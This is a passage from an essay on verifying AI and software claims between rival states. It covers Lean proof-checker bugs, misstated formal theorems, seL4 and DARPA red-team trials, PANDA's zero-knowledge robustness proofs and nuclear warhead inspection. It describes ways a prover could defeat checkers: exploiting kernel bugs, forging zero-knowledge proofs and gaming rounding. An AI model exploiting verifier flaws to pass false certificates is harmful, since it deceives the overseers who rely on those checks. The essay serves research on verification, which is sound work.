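Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the original kernel had let through. De Moura emphasises that it took two separate bugs to get the proof past two programs. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected it, but a third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developer had carried that part over from it. The episode therefore supports independent checking as long as the checkers are up to date and really independent.

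Rivals would have more reason than mathematicians to look for such flaws, because a state in breach of a treaty might badly need a false proof, which mathematicians rarely want to publish. AI has also made these flaws easier to find. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding another kernel bug earlier the same month. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, but a government could ask. If the checking state writes its own checker, its best defence is probably to copy nothing from existing ones and keep the code secret. The declaring state could then search every public checker for flaws without learning whether its false proof would pass the secret one.

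Breitner, who works on Lean, chose a more thorough remedy and had a checker proved correct. Under his supervision, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a contradiction. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the official Lean kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Trust in con-leche therefore depends on the official kernel, but only for this one proof, which anyone can examine with other checkers. Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles or runs it has a bug, so Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean now ships with both versions and two older independent checkers. A public test bench compares 36 checkers, some of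 which overlap with these, and Lean's developers particularly want to add more proofs that a checker ought to reject.

Checking a line of proof takes little computation, but AI-written proofs can be very long. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Lean's main library of mathematics, which has some 2.5 million lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He eventually compiled the proof on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The loan was harmless between colleagues, but a state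 checking a treaty partner's proof could not accept one, because whoever controls the computer can control its output.

In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published, within hours of each other, Lean-verified proofs of the same 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported both. This is the closest mathematics has come to rivals exchanging proofs, and each company could check the other's proof with free software. But neither had anything to gain from a false theorem, and both published the whole proof, which a state with secrets to protect might not do.

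### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker shows only that the formal statement is true. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The original theorem concerns positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

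If a mistake made a formal statement impossible to prove, it would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Buzzard reports that 290 of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For one question open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Artificial Wasteland found the same kind of gap in its own work, where it had claimed more in 13 statements on its pages than the files behind them proved.

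A Lean expert can usually read the formal statement easily, but not when the subject needs many definitions. The company Axiom had AI write a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who had checked all the relevant ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense in mathematics, because a mistake in the list would most likely leave out a group that exists, making the theorem false. The same reasoning would mislead a checking state. A loophole in the declaring state's safety specification makes compliance easier to prove, so a proof is not evidence that the specification is sound.

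Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their example is OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. They show that its Lean version does not follow the written argument. The formal theorem still holds, because its proof passed the checker. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, but much less to a state that only needs the conclusion. The general result matters more to states, because treaties are also written in ambiguous prose. Negotiators could reduce the problem by signing the formal specification itself, with the prose as commentary, though they would still have to agree on what each definition means.

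Lean's developers have a tool, Comparator, for proofs whose author may be dishonest. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package library, the user supplies one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The receiving side can therefore write the statement, as Necula and Lee recommended for computer code in 1996. Comparator's soundness depends on the kernel it uses, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the July bug could defeat Comparator too.

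A theorem involves no world model to dispute until somebody applies it. Huiberts pointed out that the Hirsch disproof has little practical relevance. The simplex method, the standard method for linear programming, moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof shows that this can take far too many steps. Real software works well because it uses shortcuts that this description omits. The proof about quantum computers caused a larger misunderstanding. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that it killed the dream of quantum supremacy, but it ruled out only one kind of advantage, which Aaronson had never expected to exist. A government that announced a certificate for a narrow property, a precisely stated claim about one kind of behaviour, could expect its press and rivals to exaggerate similarly.

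The last two of the five questions hardly arise in mathematics, because a theorem isn't run and keeping one secret threatens no one. They do arise for software, because a treaty partner could certify one program and run another, or keep a dangerous program secret.

### What the seL4 proof covers

An operating-system kernel has full control of a computer's hardware, so an error in it can undermine everything else. The seL4 kernel is deliberately small. It manages memory, shares out processor time and passes messages, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) described how they used the proof assistant Isabelle to specify mathematically what the kernel should do and prove that its C code does only what the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never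 crashes or performs an unsafe operation. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled machine code on some processors, and others showed that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from reading or altering data they have no authority to access.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 11, plus another 9 for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof effort found another 144.

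The seL4 developers assume that the hardware, the startup code and the low-level ARM code are correct, that the kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy. A user can deal with each assumption separately. Engineers can read and test the startup code, a chip maker can vouch for the processor, and whoever assembles the computer can decide which devices to connect. This evidence comes from outside the proof, and a treaty partner would have to get it from the state that owns the machine.

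### DARPA's attempt to hack its own aircraft

In 2012 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS Program*). Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers worked on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A hired team of security experts, or red team, tried to break into both.

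The design required proofs for only some of the software. On each aircraft, one computer controlled flight and another handled communications and mission tasks such as operating a camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into compartments that could exchange messages only along approved channels. Proofs covered the kernel and some critical components. Because the kernel guaranteed separation between compartments, unverified software such as Linux could run in one without endangering the rest. On the helicopter, the engineers could move existing software across in stages, starting by running the old system unchanged inside a single compartment.

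The red team had taken over the original quadcopter without much trouble. For the rebuilt version, it had six weeks and access to the source code, and it found no way in. In later trials, DARPA let the attackers start with control of one compartment. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) describes the summer 2015 trial on the Little Bird helicopter, in which the red team again had six weeks but could not get out of its compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

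Like all testing, six weeks of failed attacks cannot rule out that a better team or a longer trial would have succeeded. But the red team attacked the real aircraft, including the hardware, configuration and unverified code that the proofs assumed were correct. The trials therefore covered some of what the certificate could not, and the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

Treaty partners would struggle to repeat the arrangement. DARPA's red team worked for the owner of the aircraft and gained by reporting whatever it found, whereas a rival's red team would gain more by hiding a flaw to exploit in a war. The declaring state would also have to hand over source code for a military system, and perhaps the vehicle itself. A neutral team that both sides trusted would help, although it would hold secrets that both sides wanted. Even a successful trial would not show that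 the rest of the fleet ran the same software, or that the state had no other fleet.

### What AI has done to the price of a proof

Little software came with a proof largely because proofs took so much work. The one for seL4 took 11 person-years. AI has sharply reduced this work, at least in mathematics. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to roughly 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference because AI-written proofs are padded. When people pruned one about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, it shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But padding is far too small to explain the gap between 20 work-years and 11 days.

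Software provides fewer cases. The clearest is Con-leche. Breitner began his leave in July 2026, and by mid-October Lean was shipping a checker with a proof of consistency, along with a verified Rust version. The comparison with seL4 is loose, because Breitner is an expert who supervised the work closely and a proof checker, unlike most software, has a precise mathematical job. Still, it suggests that an expert can now produce a small, critical, verified program in months, which once took a team years. ARIA made a similar bet when it shifted money towards tools for verified software.

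The cost of checking the assumptions has fallen much less. AI could probably write the seL4 proof far more cheaply today, but someone would still have to check that the chip works as its maker describes and that the machine is running the certified code. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) discusses with de Moura how specifications matter more as AI writes more of the code. Two rival governments would also have to decide together what to prove.

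Now that proofs take less work, a checking state should read a missing certificate differently. When a proof took a team of specialists a decade, a state could plausibly say that it had not had time to produce one. If an expert with an AI system can verify a firewall or an access controller in a few months, that excuse is weaker for such programs, and a refusal is more suspicious. The excuse is still good for a large neural network, because nobody has yet proved one to be generally safe.

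## Proving a property of a secret neural network: the PANDA system

The Lean proofs and the seL4 proof were public, so anyone could check them line by line. A state would not publish the neural network its navy uses to recognise ships, because anyone with the weights can search for inputs that fool the network and may be able to recover some of its training data. PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues at Yale and the University of Illinois presented in August 2026, is a design for proving local robustness while the weights stay secret. Dalrymple had suggested that rivals could check safety guarantees through zero-knowledge proofs, much as some physicists hope to inspect warheads without seeing their design. PANDA does this for one narrow property of a fairly small network.

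### Replacing bends with straight lines

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

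Without activation functions, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and finding its largest value over a range of inputs would be easy. Each ReLU adds a bend to the formula. Deciding exactly whether such a network is robust is NP-hard in general, so as far as anyone knows, the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

CROWN, a 2018 algorithm that underlies many leading tools for verifying neural networks, avoids this work by computing an upper bound that may be too high but is never too low. It places one straight line above each neuron's activation function and another below it. The lines need to bound the function only over the range of values that can reach that neuron. This step, called linear relaxation, turns the network back into linear formulas, whose largest value is easy to find.

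Suppose the secret network is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the declaring state wants to prove that f never exceeds 1.2 when x is between −1 and 1. The value that reaches each neuron is then also between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that goes from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, which is (z + 1)/2. One neuron receives x, so its output is at most (x + 1)/2. The other receives −x, so its output is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

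f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The claim follows, since 1 is less than 1.2. The bound is exact here because f(x) is the absolute value of x and reaches 1 at both ends of the range.

The lines prove the claim because they still contain x. As x rises, one neuron's bound goes up by exactly as much as the other's goes down. A cruder method that tracked only the range of each neuron would not prove the claim. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so that method would show only that the sum is at most 2.

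In a deeper network, CROWN bounds the layers in order, from first to last. To bound a neuron in the fifth layer, it writes the neuron's value in terms of the fourth layer, replaces the activation functions there with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the third layer, and continues back to the input. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a weight is positive and the lower line where a weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. At the input, it takes the worst case within the permitted range. The bounds for the fifth layer then determine which lines it can use for the sixth.

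Robustness is easy to express in this form. A network that reads handwritten digits gives each digit a score and picks the highest. If it reads an image as a 7, it is robust at that image if no other digit scores higher than 7 on any image within the agreed distance. This gives nine inequalities, one for each other digit.

### Proving the bounds without revealing them

PANDA moves this calculation behind a commitment in five steps.

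1. The two states agree on an input, a radius (how far each number in the input may move), the network's architecture (its layers, their sizes and the activation function) and the claim. In the example, the claim is that f is at most 1.2 for every x within 1 of zero.
2. The declaring state runs CROWN on its own computers without any cryptography, and keeps a record of every range, line and intermediate bound.
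3. It publishes commitments to its weights and to the whole record.
4. It produces zero-knowledge proofs that the committed numbers are related as CROWN requires.
5. The checking state runs through the proofs and rejects the certificate if any of them fails or is missing.

The declaring state has to prove only that its lines are valid, not how it found them. The search is the computationally intensive part, so leaving it out of the cryptographic proof saves a great deal of work.

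Most of the proofs are of two kinds. One kind, used for multiplication by the weights, shows that committed tables of numbers satisfy an equation such as A = BC + D. The other, a lookup proof, shows that a committed number appears in a public table. If the table lists the whole numbers from zero up, the proof shows that the hidden number is not negative. If the table lists values of the activation function, the proof shows that the declaring state evaluated the function correctly.

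In the example, the declaring state would commit to its weights (1 and −1 for the hidden neurons, 1 and 1 for the output), to the two ranges, and to the slope and intercept of each line, all of which are ½. It would prove that the ranges follow from the weights, and that each line gives 0 at −1 and 1 at 1, as ReLU does. It would also prove that the coefficient of x in the final bound is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 and that the constant is ½ + ½ = 1. Finally, it would prove that 1.2 minus the constant is not negative. The checking state would see none of these numbers and would know only that a network with two ReLU neurons matches the commitment and never exceeds 1.2 on this range. It could not tell this network from ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(−x/2), which never exceeds ½.

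A line has to stay above the activation function at every point in the range, and there are infinitely many points. For ReLU, checking the two ends is enough, because its graph bends only upwards and a straight line joining two points on it cannot dip below it in between. For functions with S-shaped graphs, such as tanh, Zhong and colleagues also check the points where the curve has the same slope as the line, because the gap between a line and a smooth curve can be smallest only there or at an end of the range. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so four checks are enough.

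For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN's upper line has a slope of about 0.82, and tanh has that slope at about −0.46 and 0.46.

| Point | Line | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The line touches the curve at two of these points and is above it at the other two, so it is never below the curve between −1 and 1.

There is one more difficulty. The two middle points matter only if they fall inside the neuron's range, and showing whether they do would reveal something about the range, which depends on the secret weights. PANDA therefore uses a condition that has the same form in both cases. If u is the upper end of the range, z is the right-hand point and h is the line, the declaring state proves that

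(u − z) × (h(z) − tanh(z)) ≥ 0.

When z is inside the range, u − z is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve. When z is beyond the range, u − z is negative, so a line below the curve there still passes because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This condition rejects some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that it never accepts an invalid one and never rejects a line that CROWN chose.

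### Rounding to whole numbers

Zero-knowledge proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while a network's weights are fractions. PANDA multiplies each fraction by a scale and rounds it. With a scale of 1,000, 0.25 becomes 250 and 0.333 becomes 333. Their product, 83,250, must be divided by 1,000 to return to the original scale, which gives 83 with a remainder of 250. The declaring state also commits to the remainder, and proves that 83,250 = 1,000 × 83 + 250 and that the remainder is between 0 and 999. This prevents the state from rounding in whichever direction suits it.

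Honest rounding can still cause errors. The true product was 0.08325, and PANDA recorded 0.083. If that number were an upper bound, rounding down would have put it below the true value, which is unsafe. Zhong and colleagues found that PANDA's final bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 0.2 per cent for digit-reading networks with ReLU. For tanh networks, the difference grew with every added layer and reached 6.3 per cent in the largest. PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified, but nobody has proved that its rounding can never cause it to accept a false claim.

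This gap would worry a rival more than a customer, since the declaring state chooses the weights and could look for a network whose rounding errors add up in its favour. The checking state could insist on a margin between the proven bound and the claimed limit. In the example, the bound of 1 is well below the limit of 1.2, but a claim that f is at most 1.0001 would leave almost no margin. Another system, Azkaban, tracks rounding errors rigorously, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger.

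### What PANDA achieved

Zhong and colleagues timed PANDA on a single processor core. The table gives average results for networks that read handwritten digits.

| Layers | Neurons in each hidden layer | Activation | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | ReLU | 23 seconds | 1.0 second | 3 MB |
| 2 | 1,024 | ReLU | 42 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 4 MB |
| 3 | 1,024 | ReLU | 102 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 9 MB |
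| 4 | 1,024 | ReLU | 226 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | tanh | 334 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 32 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters (weights and biases). Proving a claim about one takes about five minutes, and checking the proof takes about ten seconds. CROWN needs less than half a second for the same claim when the weights are open, so keeping the weights secret requires several hundred times as much computation from the declaring state, which a government could easily provide.

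However, the code that Zhong and colleagues timed leaves out the parts that provide secrecy. They estimate that adding these would increase proving time by only a small constant factor, and they warn against using the present code to protect real secrets. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method is fast enough, but does not test whether it keeps a secret.

The closest earlier system, FairProof (2024), certified that a secret network would treat similar people alike. It could only handle networks with about 100 parameters because it works through the combinations of neurons that are on (passing a positive number) or off. Ten ReLU neurons have 1,024 combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. Zhong and colleagues ran FairProof on a digit-recognition network with forty hidden neurons and stopped it after 12 hours. On the small network FairProof was built for, PANDA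 produced a proof in 35 seconds and FairProof in 66, but FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and quicker to check.

### Size, depth and loose bounds

PANDA's largest network is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 60,000 times as many, and the Chinese company Moonshot released a model with about a trillion in 2025.

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN and PANDA both take time proportional to m²n³. Doubling the number of layers multiplies the work by four, and doubling their width multiplies it by eight. PANDA's largest network would have to be about 250 times as wide to have as many parameters as GPT-3, which would multiply the work by about 15 million. A proof that now takes five minutes would then take about 140 years on one core, or half a day on 100,000 cores if the work could be divided perfectly among them. This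 rough extrapolation suggests that computing time alone would not stop a determined government.

Two other obstacles are harder to remove with money. First, PANDA handles plain feed-forward networks, while large language models are transformers, which also multiply computed values by one another. PANDA's linear steps do not cover that operation. Second, the bounds become looser with depth. When a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is as much as 0.5 above ReLU. If loose bounds from earlier layers force CROWN to allow for a range from −2 to 2, the line can be as much as 1 above it. The wider gap widens the range in the next layer, which widens the gap again. After enough layers, the final bound may be too high to support any useful claim. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that cautious approximations could stay informative, and for deep networks this loosening is a good reason to agree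 with him.

Bounds can be too loose even in a small network. Consider g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), again with x between −1 and 1. It rises from 0 to a maximum of 0.5, but CROWN's lines give an upper bound of 1. A refinement called α-CROWN, which PANDA can also support, adjusts the slope of the lower line, but even the best slope only reduces the bound to 0.75. Neither method can therefore certify the true claim that g never exceeds 0.6. Splitting the range at 0 and ½ would solve the problem, because g is a straight line on each piece. In a larger network, though, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as it does in FairProof.

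Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN could already certify without hiding the network. For most of the digit-reading networks, CROWN could certify nearly every image they tried. It could certify 54 claims out of 100 for a network that sorts medical queries by risk, 18 for one that controls a simulated lunar lander, and 3 for one that distinguishes human writing from a robot's. Some of the remaining claims were probably false, but CROWN cannot distinguish false claims from true ones it fails to prove. A treaty that required robustness certificates would have to apply to networks designed to be easy to certify. Otherwise, a state with a perfectly robust network might be unable to produce a certificate.

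### What the checking state learns

The checking state learns the input, the radius, the claim and the network's architecture, including the size of every layer. The layer sizes would give a rival some idea of how much computing power the network needs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an owner could hide the exact sizes by adding dummy layers and weights, though this would make the proof longer.

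A series of certificates reveals more than a single one. If the checking state could ask for proofs that f is at most 1.2, then 1.1, then 1.0, then 0.9, and the proofs stopped after 1.0, it would learn that the lowest provable bound is between 0.9 and 1.0. Repeating this at thousands of inputs would map much of the network's behaviour, even though each proof reveals only that its claim is true. The two states would therefore need to agree in advance on the number and form of the claims.

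The inputs may also reveal something about the checking state. If that state asks for certificates only for pictures of one class of submarine, the other side will notice. SecureCROWN, another recent system, hides the input and the radius from the network's owner, but its security depends on the owner following the procedure honestly, which a treaty partner could not assume.

### What robustness at one input leaves out

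A certificate of local robustness does not show that the network's answer is right. A network that called every ship a fishing boat would be robust at every input. The certificate also does not cover inputs outside the agreed radius. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixels far more than a typical radius allows, even though a person would see the same ship. The certificate applies only to the committed weights. To know that the other side uses those weights, the checking state would need further evidence, such as zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced a given output.

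Several earlier systems certified a model's behaviour over a whole set of data. One proves how accurately a hidden decision tree classifies a set of test cases. FairZK and OATH use statistics to prove that a hidden model treats groups of people about equally. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that passing an audit on data the model's provider knew in advance does not guarantee the same result on fresh data.

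Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model. The provider commits to the model first, the auditor then draws the test cases at random, and the provider proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on them. They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the model's true error rate may be at most t, and the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ on n test cases. The chance of accepting a model whose true rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

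2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin δ of two percentage points, this probability is less than one in a thousand, and so is the probability of rejecting a model that meets the limit. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The auditor should not reuse test cases that the provider has already seen.

The same order of events would suit PANDA. The declaring state would commit to its weights, the checking state would then draw 10,000 inputs, and the declaring state would try to prove robustness at each one. For PANDA's largest ReLU network, the proofs would take about 26 days on one core, or a little over six hours on a hundred, and checking them would take a little over a day on one core. The checking state would then have a reliable estimate of how often the network is provably robust, rather than a guarantee at only one point.

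The two states would still have to agree on which collection to draw the inputs from. An estimate based on ordinary photographs of ships does not apply to photographs that an enemy has altered beyond the agreed radius.

### Hiding the argument as well

PANDA keeps the argument secret along with the weights, because the declaring state commits to the argument's ranges and lines without publishing them. The public certificates that Berrang and colleagues use can leak the design, as in the connection example. A proof about missile software might describe the software almost completely, so a state with such a proof would want to hide the proof as well as the software. Within two hours, Berrang and colleagues' scheme could verify systems with about 4,000 possible states, or about two million if the designers wrote the system as a set of simple linear rules.

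ZKSMT hides proofs about ordinary programs. Engineers often verify a program by writing a logical formula that describes how it could fail, then having an automatic solver derive a contradiction from it. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues describe a program that looks up an item's position in a list, receives −1 if the item is missing, and overwrites the entry only if the position is at least 0. The program would fail only if the lookup returned a position that is at least 0 but outside the list, which it never does. ZKSMT lets the program's owner prove that the formula leads to a contradiction without showing the formula or the derivation. The checking side learns how many steps the derivation has and how often it uses each rule of logic, but not the order in which it uses them.

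ZKSMT took a few seconds on most formulas from a standard set of program tests and 39 seconds on the slowest. A proof of 200,000 steps took about three hours, and the computer ran out of memory on larger ones. The obvious alternative, running an ordinary proof checker inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system, took 1 hour 51 minutes on a six-step proof that ZKSMT handled in 2 seconds.

When the formula is secret, the checking state cannot see what the contradiction is about. Luick and colleagues sketch a full design in which the specification and the finished program are public, while the source code and the proof stay secret. The owner would also have to prove that the secret source code does the same thing as the finished program, and they leave that part to future work.

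Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024), at Stanford, did the same for Lean with a system called zkPi. In zkPi the theorem is public and only the proof is secret, which suits a treaty better because the checking state can read what the other side has proved. The system could handle 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in its main mathematics library within four and a half minutes each. The US National Security Agency gave the work its annual award for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*.

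zkPi does not support all of Lean's features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, ran a complete Lean checker inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system instead. It took 15 to 19 minutes to prove facts as simple as n + 0 = 0 + n, which Lean itself checks in about 2 milliseconds. The resulting proofs were only 4 kilobytes long, and checking one took less than a third of a second. Much of the delay was a fixed cost that would not grow with longer proofs. Even so, proofs with millions of lines, like those that AI systems now write, are far beyond anything these experiments attempted.

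Hiding the proof also makes a bug in the checker more dangerous. Google recently used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that the security company Trail of Bits then found bugs in Google's checking code and used them to forge a proof that it had an even faster algorithm. The proof passed Google's check, although Trail of Bits had no such algorithm.

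Wang and colleagues used the Lean checker nanoda, which accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Because that disproof was public, Lean's developers could study it and repair their kernel. If its author had hidden it in a zero-knowledge proof, everyone else would have seen only that a checker had accepted it.

If the proof is public, the checking state can protect itself by running a checker that the declaring state has never seen. A hidden proof removes this protection, because the declaring state has to run the checker itself and can search its code for flaws. The order that Luck and colleagues recommend for test data would help here too. The declaring state could commit to its proof, then receive the checker, and then show in zero knowledge that the committed proof passes. It could no longer adapt the proof to a flaw in the checker, but the checking state would need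 a new checker for the next certificate.

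## Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

PANDA lets a network's owner prove something about its weights while keeping them secret. Physicists have tried to do the same for nuclear warheads and have tested their methods on metal cubes and uranium. Their work is the closest precedent for a rival checking an object it is not allowed to see.

Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. But *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each delivery system and did not monitor the warheads themselves. It also left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage. A treaty that cut whole stockpiles would need inspectors to confirm that each item offered for dismantlement was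 a real warhead, because a state could otherwise dismantle fakes and hide the real ones.

The warhead's owner, whom arms controllers call the host, cannot simply open the casing for inspectors, because the design would help other countries build better weapons and let an adversary study the host's weapons.

### Attributes and templates

Inspectors can identify a warhead by checking it against an agreed list of attributes. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and that its isotopes were in a suitable range. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. A plain lump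 of plutonium with enough mass and suitable isotopes would pass all three checks.

The alternative is to compare each item with a reference warhead, or template, that both sides already accept as real. Nobody then has to define a warhead, and to pass, a fake has to resemble the reference in everything the instrument can measure.

With either method, the instrument collects secret design information. Engineers therefore designed information barriers, which analyse the raw data internally and display only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it to show a pass. Neither can be sure if the barrier uses a modern chip, because the chip has millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

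### Counting to the same number

In *Nature* in 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a protocol that never records the secret. They had earlier explained the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice has two cups of 60 marbles and wants to show Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing the number. Out of his sight, she puts 40 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He learns that the cups match, but not how many marbles each held.

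In a warhead inspection, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets, and a fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the host can add some in advance by exposing the tube to neutrons, and the tube stores the result without electronics.

1. The two sides agree on a dose of neutrons and on N, the number of bubbles that this dose would produce in a detector with nothing in front of it.
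2. Without the inspector present, the host preloads several sets of detectors with the complement of a genuine warhead's signal. If a warhead would let through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles at some position, and N is 1,000, the host preloads that detector with 400.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and the energy of the neutrons, and decides at random which preloaded set goes behind the reference and which behind each item under test.
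4. The host exposes the items to the neutrons, and both sides count the bubbles. If everything matches, every detector shows about 1,000.

The inspector also learns nothing about the warhead's design from the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The preload contributes a variance of 400 and the exposure 600, so the total is 1,000, the same as it would be with no warhead there. The inspector could have predicted both the average and the variance before the inspection, and so learns only that the items match.

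The random choice in step 3 makes cheating risky. A host with a fake could prepare one set of detectors to complement the reference and another to complement the fake. Both items would pass if the inspector happened to pair each with its matching set, but if the inspector reversed the pairing, neither result would be flat.

### How much each round adds

A host who presents one reference and one fake has a one-in-two chance of passing a round. If the host has to prepare new detectors and the inspector chooses again each time, the chance of passing every round falls to a quarter after two rounds, an eighth after three and 1 in 32 after five. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) accordingly gives the inspector 50 per cent confidence after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

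These figures give the chance that a fake would pass inspection, which differs from the chance that an item that has passed is fake. An inspector who initially saw a 50 per cent chance of a fake would lower that to about 3 per cent after the item passed five rounds. One who was initially 90 per cent sure of cheating would still see a 22 per cent chance after five rounds, and would need ten to get below 1 per cent. Rivals should therefore expect to need more rounds than friends to reach the same confidence.

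Testing several items at once is faster. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider testing ten items, including the reference, with ten sets of detectors. A host that fakes the other nine must guess which set the inspector will put behind the reference, and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. If the test misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. Three rounds would reduce it to less than 1 per cent.

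Computers can repeat a cryptographic challenge until the chance of successful cheating is negligible, but each warhead measurement may take hours. A panel at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the protocol in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) doubted that anyone would make many more than tens of measurements per object, and thought neither side would tolerate a false alarm.

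### Cubes of steel and aluminium

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood in place of a warhead. A generator sent neutrons of 14 million electronvolts through the cubes to a row of seven bubble detectors. Ten exposures of about four minutes each gave a total N of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

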